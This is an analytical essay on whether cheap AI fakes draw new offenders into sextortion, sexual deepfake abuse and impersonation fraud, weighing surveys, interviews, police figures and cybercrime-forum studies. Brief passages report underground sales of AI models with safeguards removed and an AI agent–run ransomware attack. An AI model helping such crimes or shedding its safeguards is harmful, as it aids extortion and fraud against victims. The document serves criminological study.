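AI did not start the surge in organised sextortion, which began in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. The new offenders relied on scripts they copied by hand and pictures boys had taken of themselves. They also posed as girls without using AI, often with photographs and videos of real women.

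AI can change the step at which most attempts fail, which is getting a picture from the victim. According to Snapchat's figures, about seven in ten teenagers who engage with an extortionist never send him one. If he can make a sexual deepfake from an ordinary photograph, he doesn't need the victim to send a picture, and he doesn't need a false identity or a conversation either. He can then threaten anyone whose face is online, including people too careful to send a stranger anything. He can also threaten somebody other than the person in the picture. In July 2026 Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images, described a case in which criminals took photographs of pupils from a school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them and tried to blackmail the school. The foundation described the case as it and the National Crime Agency launched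 a campaign to warn parents about sharing pictures (Muncaster, 2026, *NCA Issues Warning to Parents As Shared Child Photos Exploited by AI*).

Fakes were part of sextortion well before generative AI. In the 2015 survey, 8.6% of the minors said the offender had created a fake image. Thorn's figure for 2020 to 2023 is not much higher, at 11%, and most of those cases did not involve AI. The offender usually sent an ordinary photograph of the child's face with a nude picture of somebody else, claiming that both showed the same person.

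The reports allow a rough ceiling on AI's share in those years. Only 31% of them described how the offender got the picture. If 11% of those involved a fake and less than half of the fakes were edited or generated, then under 2% of all the reports included an edited or AI-made picture of the victim. The true share could be higher, because most reports didn't include where the picture came from, or lower, because Thorn's researchers acknowledge that some victims may have found it less embarrassing to say a picture was fake. Raffile and colleagues, writing a few months after that data ends, found AI in "a fraction" of large-scale operations. One of their examples is at least eight reports from mothers in the Houston area in October 2022, but a parent would have had trouble telling an AI-made picture from an edited one.

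The tools have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable count exists for 2025 or 2026. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million of those after finding suspected abuse images in data for training AI. In more than 182,000 of the others, offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. That figure covers every kind of exploitation, and NCMEC does not say how many cases involved blackmail. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) adds that such reports are not a count of victims and that many do not show what part AI played.

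Real pictures evidently still have value to offenders. In August 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into the social media accounts of adults and children to steal intimate images (SC Media, *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users*, 2026). Some advertise the images they steal, so blackmail is not the only use. But an extortionist who could frighten people just as well with a fake would have less reason to steal real pictures. A victim can say that a fake picture is fake, and may be believed. As fakes become more familiar, victims may be able to say the same about real pictures, which would weaken the threat that sextortion depends on.

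A fake is more useful to someone who knows the victim but has no sexual pictures of her. Former boyfriends in the 2015 survey usually had such pictures already, but a pupil with a grudge against a classmate usually does not. NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States in which pupils use undressing apps on their classmates. It describes the pupils as making and spreading the pictures, not as demanding anything in return.

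## Who makes sexual deepfakes and why

A pupil who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and demands nothing must want something different from an extortionist. Researchers have studied motives by surveying adults, interviewing people who admit to making sexual deepfakes, and reading the requests of people who pay for them. South Korean police publish the ages of suspects in sexual deepfake cases. These sources cover different people, so the typical maker looks like a teenager in the police figures and a man in his thirties in the interviews.

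### How many adults admit to it

For *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (2026), Rebecca Umbach, a criminologist at Google, and her colleagues asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States whether, since turning 18, they had made, shared or threatened to share fake sexual images of another adult without permission. According to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), 3.2% reported doing at least one of these things with AI, and another 1.4% with altered images that did not involve AI. The rate for AI was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US.

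The simple average of those three rates is 4.1%, so the researchers presumably weighted the overall figure by population, which means it mostly reflects the American rate. Each country had about 2,400 respondents, so roughly 290 people admitted an offence, half of them British. All the survey's evidence on motives comes from this group.

The 3.2% does not show that the share of offenders has nearly doubled since mid-2023, when *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found a rate of 1.8% in ten countries. The 3.2% includes photographs, but the 1.8% covers only videos. The researchers in 2023 asked people who admitted altering images whether the result was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake, so a man who had used an undressing app on a photograph would not have counted. The two surveys also drew on different companies' panels, and the earlier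 one did not include the UK, which had the highest rate in the later one.

Only Australia and the United States appear in both surveys. The American rate was 2.6% both times, while the Australian rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. The later survey asked a much broader question, which may explain the Australian rise.

Two more surveys show how much results depend on what researchers ask and whom they ask. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite a survey they published in 2022, which covered all kinds of digitally altered sexual images. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026), in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*, surveyed young people in Spain about fakes of people close to them, such as friends, relatives and classmates.

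| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share admitting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published 2022 | 6,109 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Making, sharing or threatening to share altered sexual images | About 8% |
| Mid-2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | The same acts, but only with deepfake videos | 1.8% |
| Mid-2024 | 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in Spain | Making fake sexual content of people they know, with AI or similar tools | 11.8% |
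| Published 2026 | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | Making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images | 3.2% |

These figures are not a credible trend, since they would imply a collapse, a sixfold rise and another collapse. Even within the 2023 survey, 1.0% of people reported making a sexual deepfake video when asked one question, and 0.6% reported making deepfakes of "ordinary" people when asked another. The researchers asked the second question only of respondents who already knew something about deepfakes.

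The recent surveys also asked whether people had ever done these things, not whether they had done them in the past year. Someone who tried an app once in 2023 would still be counted in 2030. The figures therefore do not measure the offender population in any given period, which is needed to detect an entry effect.

Online surveys can also mismeasure rare behaviour. If one respondent in a hundred ticks "yes" out of carelessness or mischief, those people could make up nearly a third of the 3.2%. Conversely, some real offenders will answer "no" out of shame or fear of the law. The two errors may not cancel out, and they may differ between countries, which is one reason to be cautious about the high British rate.

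### The reasons people give

The most common reasons people gave Umbach's team for making sexual deepfakes were experimenting with the technology and showing off. People who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Malice was less common, but 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Money motivated 12% of makers and 20% of sharers.

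These answers are hard to reconcile with the finding that offenders most often targeted a current or former sexual partner. Curiosity about an app does not explain why someone tries it on his former girlfriend. He may well be both curious about the app and angry with her, and "experimenting" is easier to admit than anger, even anonymously, so I would treat the 22% as a minimum.

People reported sharing deepfakes of men (56%) more often than of women (41%). In the 2023 survey, too, men were more likely than women to report that someone had made a deepfake of them. On MrDeepFakes, by contrast, 95% of the people most often depicted were women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that actresses and singers seldom answer surveys, and that extortionists, who often target men, may never post their fakes publicly. A third explanation is that men make fakes of their male friends and share them privately,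 so counts of public websites would miss them.

The survey also found that 18% of respondents (29% of men and 8% of women) had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, most often out of curiosity. Even if every admitted offender was also a viewer, more than four-fifths of viewers had not made, shared or threatened to share anything, although free tools were easy to find. This fits Wikström's moral filter better than a model in which anyone will offend if the price is low enough, though some of those viewers may not have wanted a picture of their own.

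### Ten makers and their excuses

Interviews can reveal what tick-box answers miss, but they reach very few people. In June 2024 Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 Australians found by a recruitment company, 10 of whom had committed sexual deepfake abuse and 15 of whom had been victims. The offenders were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, with an average age of 37. All of them had both made and shared images.

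Some creators described curiosity about the process. One spoke of the buzz of being able to create such a thing. Another, who used AI tools at work and had seen how powerful some of them could be, said his interest in AI was part of why he got involved. Curiosity was particularly common among those over 35, who said having grown up without such technology made it more tempting. But it was seldom the only motive, and curiosity alone would not explain why they showed the result to others.

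Anger was the motive only where a relationship had ended or the other person had turned down an advance. After his relationship with an employee ended, one man sent fake images of her to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. He called the images "art". He also told the interviewer that he would not normally hurt anybody and was surprised at how far he had gone. In this he resembles Cornish and Clarke's provoked offender.

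Others did it for their friends' approval. One man made pictures and videos of his friends in sexual acts with other men for their stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Another mocked a friend whom the group thought was "acting a bit gay". These cases help to explain why so many of the people depicted in the surveys are men. A third man said his friends were in awe of his fakes and asked how he had made them. He had also passed round real pictures of women he had slept with. To him, those were trophies, while the fakes showed off his skill.

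None of the ten perpetrators said they had wanted money, but four of the victims described strangers who met them online, faked sexual images of them and demanded payment. These accounts are consistent if they describe different offenders. Professional extortionists have little reason to take part in research, so a study that relies on volunteers will tend to find people who made the images as a joke or after a romantic rejection.

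Flynn and colleagues compare the offenders' accounts with the "techniques of neutralization" that Gresham Sykes and David Matza described in 1957, which are the ways people excuse themselves for breaking a rule they accept, such as denying that anyone was hurt or blaming the victim. One offender belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated pictures from a woman's paid subscription account. A few objected, but the group decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. He called the behaviour immature but not harmful. Another said that a fake does harm when it is meant to look real, but not when it is clearly a joke.

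An offender may have thought of the excuse he gives an interviewer only after the offence. An excuse he already had beforehand lowered his reluctance and helped cause the offence, while one he thought of later only made him feel better, though it could still make a second offence easier. Some victims also played down what had happened to them, and one called it "a very stupid joke that went too far", so offenders are evidently not the only people who think this way.

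Fear of punishment seems to have played almost no part. No offender in the study had faced legal action. Three of the victims had gone to the police, who took no action, and one officer advised deleting the photo. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty these offenders had reason to expect was already close to zero before AI made the pictures easy to produce, so AI could have lowered it only slightly.

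Flynn and colleagues conclude that commercial AI tools, social acceptance and the lack of punishment have drawn in a broader range of people who might not otherwise have offended. Their sample gives this only mixed support, because seven of the ten people in it had also abused real intimate images. If those seven did that first, the tools gave existing offenders another method. The other three look more like newcomers. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, which they were not, finding three newcomers in such a small sample would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

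### What buyers wanted

Buyers on MrDeepFakes wrote down what they wanted. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* counts 830 paid requests and analyses the wording of a random 263. In 23.7%, buyers tied the request to their own sexual pleasure. In 7%, they presented it as a service to other members, usually saying that nobody had yet made a video of a particular woman and that many people would enjoy one. A few wanted to feel power over the target, including one who thought a video might humble an actress with a large ego.

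The researchers could not identify a motive for the remaining two-thirds or so of the requests. Sexual pleasure may well be the motive for most of those too, since people requesting pornography on a pornography forum don't need to explain why they want it. Its absence from the leading reasons in Umbach's survey of makers is therefore suspicious. Survey respondents can choose a more presentable reason, whereas buyers have to describe what they want accurately to get the right video.

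Most buyers did not know the person they wanted depicted, so they were unlikely to be seeking revenge on a former partner, the classic motive for sharing real intimate pictures. Users could still be possessive about strangers, and one buyer wrote of loving an actress just as she was while ordering a fake of her. Because the site allowed only fakes of celebrities, we can learn little from it about what people want from fakes of someone they know. The rule was loosely applied, though. Of the 1,942 people depicted most often, 14% fell short of the site's own threshold for fame, and two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom were barely known online.

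As with swatting, the trade had few providers and many customers. Only 657 users uploaded more than 95% of the site's roughly 43,000 videos. Over 90% of the 707 buyers made a single public request, although some may have later dealt with their seller in private. Seven buyers said they had joined or first posted because they wanted a particular video. Such people could now use an app instead, which would increase the number of makers without increasing the number of people who wanted such a picture and got it.

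### Teenagers in the police figures

Adult surveys leave out minors, the group that worries schools most. Umbach's team asked only about acts people had committed since turning 18, against other adults, so the results could not include a fifteen-year-old who made a sexual deepfake of a classmate.

In South Korean police figures, teenagers were 65% of deepfake suspects in 2021, 74% in January to July 2024, 81% in January to November 2024 and about 62% in the year to October 2025. Their share rose between 2021 and 2024 but then fell below its 2021 level, so the figures don't show a steady shift towards younger suspects.

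Police began a crackdown in August 2024, while public alarm was leading schools to report far more cases. These changes probably explain much of the rise in teenagers' share of suspects to 81%, but they cannot explain the earlier rise to 74%. Schools can often name the pupil who made a fake they report, so more school reports bring in suspects who are nearly all teenagers. The increase after the crackdown began must also have been sharper than the rise to 81%, because that figure includes the months before it. If two-thirds of the suspects counted in that figure came after July, about 85% of those later suspects were teenagers.

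The fall to 62% could mean that the wave of school reports had passed, that police had become better at tracing adults, or that more adults had started offending. We can't tell which from the ages alone. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* reports that over 90% of the deepfake suspects in the 2025 crackdown were in their teens or twenties, which leaves about 30% in their twenties. It also reports that foreign platforms answered only 58% of police requests for data, and an adult who deals with strangers through such a platform is harder to identify than a boy in a class chat.

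The lower shares for teenagers that also circulate, 47.6% for the 2025 crackdown and 46.9% for 2026, cover all online sexual offences, many of which have older suspects. Police do not seem to have published a share for deepfakes alone in 2026, so the deepfake series ends in October 2025.

Teenagers could make up these shares of suspects even if most makers were adults, if teenagers were caught more often. If a teenager who makes a fake had a 10% chance of becoming a suspect and an adult had a 2% chance, teenagers would be 62% of suspects while making up only a quarter of makers. The 2021 figure matters more than the peak because most suspects were already teenagers before the image generators of 2022 and the apps built on them. If cheap tools shifted the mix of Korean offenders towards the young, much of that shift had happened by 2021.

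In the Spanish survey, 6% of respondents aged 16 to 19 admitted making sexual fakes of people they knew, compared with 15% of those aged 20 to 24 and 14% of those aged 25 to 29. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido had expected the teenagers to be the most likely to make them. Older respondents had had more years to make them, but not many more years with easy tools. More teenagers had shared such images (9%) than had made them, so a few makers may supply a larger group who share them.

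But the survey covered only people aged 16 to 29, and some of the best-known offenders were younger. In September 2023 boys in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, used a bot on a messaging app to make fake nudes of dozens of girls at their school. Some of the boys in this and similar Spanish cases were under 14 and so too young to be criminally responsible. A surge in offending at 13 or 14 could lead to many police and school cases without showing up in the survey.

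Surveys of minors have mostly asked about victims. The Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026, and ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* reports that AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), by the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, reports that at least one young person in 25 had been a victim of online sexual abuse involving AI before 18 or had a close friend who had. Several friends of one victim could all count towards that figure, so the share of victims must be lower. The share of makers could be lower still, because a few boys can target dozens of girls.

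The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* drew on interviews with 52 people, including teachers, police and platform staff, and concluded that it was unclear how common it is for pupils to use undressing apps on one another.

Finding the tools takes hardly any effort. One of the Australian offenders searched the web, found a site and uploaded a picture. Flynn and colleagues also note that undressing apps advertise on ordinary social media feeds, and suspect that the adverts lead some people to drift into offending. Clarke's point about regular exposure makes that plausible, but nobody can test it without knowing who saw the adverts and what they did next.

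American counts of AI-related reports cannot replace a survey. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites a rise in reports to NCMEC involving generative AI from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Amazon's search of its training data then swelled the total for 2025. The number depends on what companies look for and how they label it. In 2024, Google reported hundreds of thousands of items to NCMEC in a category that combines computer-generated images with drawings and cartoons. One person can generate thousands of pictures, and a picture of a child who does not exist impersonates nobody. The fourteenfold rise in reports is therefore compatible with almost any change in the number of people responsible.

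### Whether the motives are new

People abused real intimate images for much the same reasons before AI could fake them. Umbach and Henry analysed answers from over 16,000 people in ten countries about every kind of image-based sexual abuse, including secret filming and sharing a partner's pictures. More than one in ten admitted at least one act, and both men and women most often said they had done it because it was funny. Offenders were disproportionately men, young people and LGBT+ people. In the Spanish survey, men and LGBT+ people were also disproportionately likely to share fakes, but age made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for education and other factors.

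The excuses people give for making sexual deepfakes are also familiar from other image-based abuse. For eSafety's *Image-based abuse perp motivations*, Australian researchers interviewed 16 adults who had committed such abuse. The interviewees showed little remorse, played down what they had done and tended to blame the victim. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier American offenders who had shared real pictures "for the upvotes". Pride in workmanship has a precedent too. A study of men who secretly photographed up women's skirts found that they judged one another's pictures as craftsmen would.

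Offenders and their targets may also have been young before undressing apps existed. In *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues (2026) collected accounts of 3,254 episodes of image abuse that adults aged 18 to 28 remembered from childhood. Other young people were responsible for 30% and adults for 29%, with the rest unidentified. Many of those episodes must predate the apps.

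This makes it hard to argue that AI has changed the average motive by bringing in a different kind of person. Settling the question would take comparable samples of makers from before and after the tools became easy to use, and none exist. In 2023, Umbach and colleagues did not ask about motives for deepfakes. Offenders in the Spanish survey gave their motives for digital sexual abuse in general, and separately said why they thought people made such content with AI. Their own motives included wanting attention and wanting to flirt, but the survey cannot show that either led anyone to make a deepfake.

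Some of the evidence fits better with the idea that the tool itself creates a motive. Experimenting with the technology was among the most common reasons makers gave, and nobody could be curious about undressing apps before they existed. This is probably the only motive in these studies that AI created. It may be weaker than it looks, because curiosity is a convenient excuse and was seldom the Australians' only motive. The novelty should wear off within weeks, so it would help to know when people made deepfakes, but the surveys asked how often they had done so, not when.

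Some offenders have also used fakes for purposes that real pictures would serve less well, such as a stag party joke showing a friend in bed with another man. The joke didn't need a real picture, and few people could have got one. But most uses of fakes are ones people already had for real pictures, such as humiliating someone, as one man wanted to do to his former employee.

The larger change is in who can be a target, since a fake requires only a picture of someone's face. A pupil can now make one of a girl he has never been close to, and his motive may be one that schoolboys have long had. Many more people could therefore start making fakes with hardly any change in motive, and the Korean and Spanish school cases are consistent with this.

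People may also feel less moral reluctance about fakes. In the 2023 survey, respondents thought that making a deepfake of an ordinary person deserved criminal punishment, but less so than secretly filming someone. They also judged paying somebody else to make a deepfake more harshly than making it oneself, perhaps because going to that trouble, which an app removes, suggests malice. In a companion study to the 2026 survey, listed by Google Research, the same 7,231 people strongly condemned sexual deepfakes but found those for private use less unacceptable than those meant for others. Somebody who would never secretly film another person may therefore consider making a fake for private use.

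### When the fake has to be believed

The most common motives for making sexual deepfakes are a poor guide to deceptive impersonation, because several of them depend on people knowing that the image is fake. The man whose friends asked how he had made his pictures could enjoy their admiration only by telling them. A deepfake of the groom works as a stag party joke because everyone in the room knows it is fake. By contrast, a fraudster who cloned a voice would lose the money if he told the victim it was fake, and showing off to his friends would create witnesses.

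The excuses for sexual deepfakes do not transfer well to voice-cloning fraud either. Someone looking at a fake picture on his phone can half believe that nobody was hurt because "it's only a fake." That excuse works less well for someone who uses a cloned voice to take a grandmother's savings, because she loses real money. He could still tell himself that the bank will refund her, but he would have to come up with that excuse himself, while someone who makes a fake picture as a joke can repeat what his friends say.

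The motive most likely to carry over from sexual deepfakes to deceptive impersonation is the wish to harm a particular person. One of the Australians, angry that his partner had cheated on him and left, set up profiles in the man's name on three dating apps, with fake nude pictures for anyone who got in touch. He avoided photographs that could be traced to himself. This was both a sexual deepfake and a deceptive impersonation, because the strangers on the apps had to believe they were talking to his former partner. After a woman turned him down, another man threatened to fake nude photos of her and tell people she had sent them to him.

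These two had to deceive somebody but did not have to collect any money, the step where most beginners in fraud would get stuck. Between 22% and 26% of the makers and sharers in the 2026 survey wanted to destroy a reputation. A cloned voice or a forged message could also do that, and for some of them a believable lie would have worked better than a naked picture. The survey did not cover whether any of them had tried either method.

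## Whether cheap fakes bring newcomers into fraud

Nobody seems to have surveyed people who steal with cloned voices, as Umbach's team did with makers of sexual deepfakes. The best substitute is what criminals write to one another. Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussion of AI. They found little sign that AI had helped beginners. Their study is the strongest evidence against the idea that cheaper fakes simply bring newcomers into crime for money.

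### What forum members did with AI

The researchers kept 97,895 threads that members started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read 3,203 of them closely. A language model chose part of this sample, and it mostly picked long posts about programming with AI. Those posts alone would have been misleading, because the random samples showed that other uses were far more common.

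Many beginners were excited about chatbots that sellers said they had rebuilt for crime. Members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that any beginner had learned a skill or built a working tool with these chatbots. The apparent makers of one much-publicised service admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

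People who could already program got more out of AI. They saved time on ordinary code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies, and said that users had to know enough to spot its mistakes. When one member explained how to use a chatbot to help hide malicious software from antivirus programs, another replied that if criminals worked like that, a security analyst could work only an hour a day.

However, a fraudulent phone call needs no code, so a beginner who gets nothing from a programming assistant might still benefit a lot from a cloned voice. Members' comments about fraud and deception are more relevant to impersonation.

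AI had spread furthest in schemes that earn very little each time, such as ad-funded websites full of filler text, social media bots, romance scams and paid sexual chat under a false identity. People in these trades had relied on automation and stock pictures long before ChatGPT. In early 2025, one seller of sexual content wrote that they had spent earnings on a better computer and software and now answered customers in a cloned voice in real time. This is an intensity effect, because the seller was already in business.

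Members' discussions of using cloned voices or fake video to defraud companies and consumers were mostly about news reports. The number of threads on voice cloning stayed low and steady, even as the price of a clone fell to a few dollars or nothing. The researchers concluded that this kind of fraud is probably confined to more professional groups. But they searched for general terms such as "AI" and "generative" and for the names of chatbots, not for "deepfake" or "voice clone", so they would have missed some threads on the subject.

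A smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), did find sellers in this market. It analysed more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that some sellers advertised AI systems that would phone people and deal with victims automatically. It also reports short-lived services and disputes over quality, so the advertisements are better evidence of what sellers hoped to sell than of what worked.

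### Crowded trades

People in the low-paid trades complained of overcrowding. In late 2023 one user, discussing AI-generated influencers, bet that if 5,000 forum members copied the idea, 4,995 would fail, because success took money for advertising and fake followers. Others said customers for sexual chat had become suspicious of anything automated, and advised a member who worked with a real woman to charge more for her. Owners of filler websites reported falling returns from 2024 onward. They blamed Google's AI summaries and responded by using AI to publish more pages.

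This is close to the saturation that Herley and Florêncio described for phishing. But people who are doing badly have more reason to post, and one user pointed out that the successful few would never want to attract attention. Hughes and colleagues answer that a working method normally leads to a market in tools and guides, and they found no such market for voice or video fraud. The history of sextortion supports their argument, since working blackmail scripts quickly became public.

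The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read a sample of 575. Many members had taken up AI coding tools from January, much as the software industry had, but newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. Members often announced a program they had finished with AI's help, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software work were falling, and in a typical thread about money, members mentioned low-paid manual work alongside income from fraud.

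More members were also cheating one another, usually by selling access to AI services that they did not have. A wave of hopeful newcomers may therefore provide income for existing criminals, as Herley and Florêncio suspected happened in phishing, without posing much of a threat to anyone else.

### People who never join a forum

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that their data leave out invitation-only groups, organised gangs and people who talk only in private. The data also leave out offenders who have nothing to do with hacker culture. For example, the scripts behind the rise in financial sextortion spread through ordinary public websites and among friends in Nigeria, so someone who studied only hacking forums in 2021 could easily have missed the largest recent influx into online extortion.

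Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied Dread, a forum with much more discussion of fraud, which people can reach only through anonymity software. They collected posts and comments from 50,761 accounts in nine of its communities and divided the work of fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Members talked about AI a great deal in the communities that share knowledge, but very little in those concerned with exploiting banks and moving money. Some of this gap may be due to the small size of the communities on banks and laundering, which contain under 5% of the posts and comments.

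The figures on specialisation may be more informative about newcomers. About 72% of the accounts posted about a single stage of fraud, while the 9% that covered three or more stages wrote almost half of the posts. Only 7% of accounts ever posted in the laundering community. Some of the others may know how to launder money without discussing it, but most people who take an interest in fraud seem to learn one part of it. A cheap voice clone gives beginners one more part, but they still depend on people who know the rest.

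### Reports that the barriers are falling

Companies that sell protection against crime tend to say that AI brings newcomers into fraud. In The Irish Times (2026), Ciara Weldon of Hiscox said that cyber fraud used to require skilled criminals with good language and impersonation skills, whereas AI lets a "relatively unsophisticated criminal" do it. Weldon did not say how many such criminals there were, and Hiscox sells insurance against the crime she describes.

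Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) has more specific evidence. It reports that free-to-download AI models are catching up with commercial ones, underground markets sell AI services with the safeguards removed, and hackers are growing used to the tools. Its main example is a ransomware attack, in which a criminal holds a victim's data hostage. A single hacker had AI agents write the code, steal the data and negotiate with the victim. An employee of Sysdig, the security company that reported the attack, said someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

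An analyst at another company told Axios that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address the victim was supposed to pay. The attacker had apparently mishandled the encryption too, so paying would not have recovered the data. An experienced criminal would probably have noticed both mistakes. The attack shows how far AI can take a lone criminal, but also that he can still fail to collect any money. The cases all involve hacking, not impersonation, and most of the people quoted work for security companies, which gain customers when attacks look easy.

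*How identity fraud is changing in the age of AI* (Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin, 2025) reports that identity fraud is declining around the world while attacks become much more complex. This does not fit a mass entry of beginners with cheap fakes, which one would expect to produce more attacks and cruder ones. All three authors work for Sumsub, another company with something to sell, in this case identity checks. The warning about complexity is good for its business, but the decline in volume is a little easier to believe because reporting it is not.

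Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a report that the university produced with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. After four months of consultations and interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement, the researchers found "a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime", particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child abuse material, although criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage.

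The team attributed the acceleration to AI's ability to automate criminal activity and increase its volume, which is an intensity effect, but did not count offenders. It recommended a new police taskforce whose work would include collating data from across British forces on criminal groups' use of AI, which suggests nobody was doing so. Many of the interviewees would benefit from the extra resources, but they also see cases that never reach a forum.

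AI companies can see how criminals use their models, and some publish reports on misuse. Hughes and colleagues cite one from Google in January 2025 and one from Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic described a cyber-espionage group that used a coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale. According to Hughes and colleagues, the striking cases almost always involve states or groups linked to them, and critics have questioned how well such attacks work. The companies generally do not release the underlying data, and they have an interest in showing that they catch abuse and perhaps also that their models are capable.

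Reports of this kind reveal little about newcomers, because a beginner who asks for three scam messages and gives up doesn't merit a case study. But the companies could probably do more than anyone to settle the question by publishing how many accounts they close for fraud and how many of those users already seemed to know how to commit it.

### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects the public's reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to give separate figures for AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Of the roughly one million complaints in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total.

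| Type of crime | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2024 | Complaints, 2025 | AI-related, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | 4,356 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | 260 |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | 135 |
| Confidence and romance scams | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | 626 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | 803 |

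In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. A cloned voice should help with this as much as with any fraud, but complaints rose only 15% in two years. Over the same period, complaints about people posing as government officials more than doubled, though a cloned voice adds little there because these impostors usually claim to represent an office and do not copy the voice of someone the victim knows. The two frauds have not grown in proportion to how much a cloned voice should help.

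The number of fraud complaints that mention AI depends on what victims noticed. Someone who never realized a voice was cloned may not mention AI, so the true number of AI frauds is probably higher. The count could also include frauds without any impersonation, since a person who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme might mention AI too.

The FBI reports that investment complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. It infers from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

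AI-related losses come more from large operations than from beginners. Investment fraud makes up about 70% of them, averaging roughly $145,000 per complaint. Calls that use a relative's cloned voice to plead for help, the standard example of voice cloning, account for a little over $5 million. Families may report these calls less often, but a thousand newcomers who each took a few thousand dollars through them would hardly change the national total.

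Ashraf cites Europol, which describes deepfakes as a significant threat to law enforcement up to 2030, and an Interpol assessment that found an alarming rise in AI-enabled deepfake scams and industrial-scale fraud in Asia. Interpol estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

Profits like that might attract newcomers. But the groups that adopted AI first may already have been the most successful, in which case much of the difference would have existed without it. The early users' advantage should also shrink as more fraudsters use AI.

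Incident counts raise the same difficulty. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes* that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. Impersonation for profit was the "largest, most repetitive thread". A few groups reusing a method would produce this repetition, but so would many people copying the same advertisement.

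*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) comes closest to a direct test using routine activity theory. It applied a version of the theory adapted to cybercrime to 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes worldwide between 2019 and 2025. Cases increased sharply after 2022. Victims shifted from companies towards individuals, whose losses later also grew.

The abstract reports findings on trends, victims, losses and countries, but not on who the offenders were, how many there were or whether they had committed fraud before. It also reports that the results support the theory's assumptions about motivated offenders, but because the theory takes such offenders as given, a rise in cases cannot show whether they were new to fraud.

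The shift towards individuals could come from beginners, who might target them because companies are harder to rob. It could also come from existing groups, if AI has made smaller victims worth the trouble, as Brundage and colleagues predicted. Journalists may also have become more willing to report an ordinary family's loss. The study covers only the small share of frauds that somebody documented publicly, with 167 cases over seven years, while the FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 alone. It is unlikely to include a lone beginner who stole $400.

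### Who runs impersonation fraud

When investigators know who is responsible, they usually describe an organisation. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, more than a third of all losses reported to IC3. The FBI attributes these scams largely to forced-labour compounds in Southeast Asia. An American task force is pursuing the leaders of the worst compounds, who include affiliates of Chinese organised crime.

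Forced labour complicates the idea of a new offender. If traffickers lock a man who has never committed fraud in a compound and order him to send scam messages, a count of individuals would include him as a newcomer, even though he did not start because a tool made fraud cheaper or easier. If the compound's managers replace him with a language model, the number of people committing fraud will fall while the number of frauds rises.

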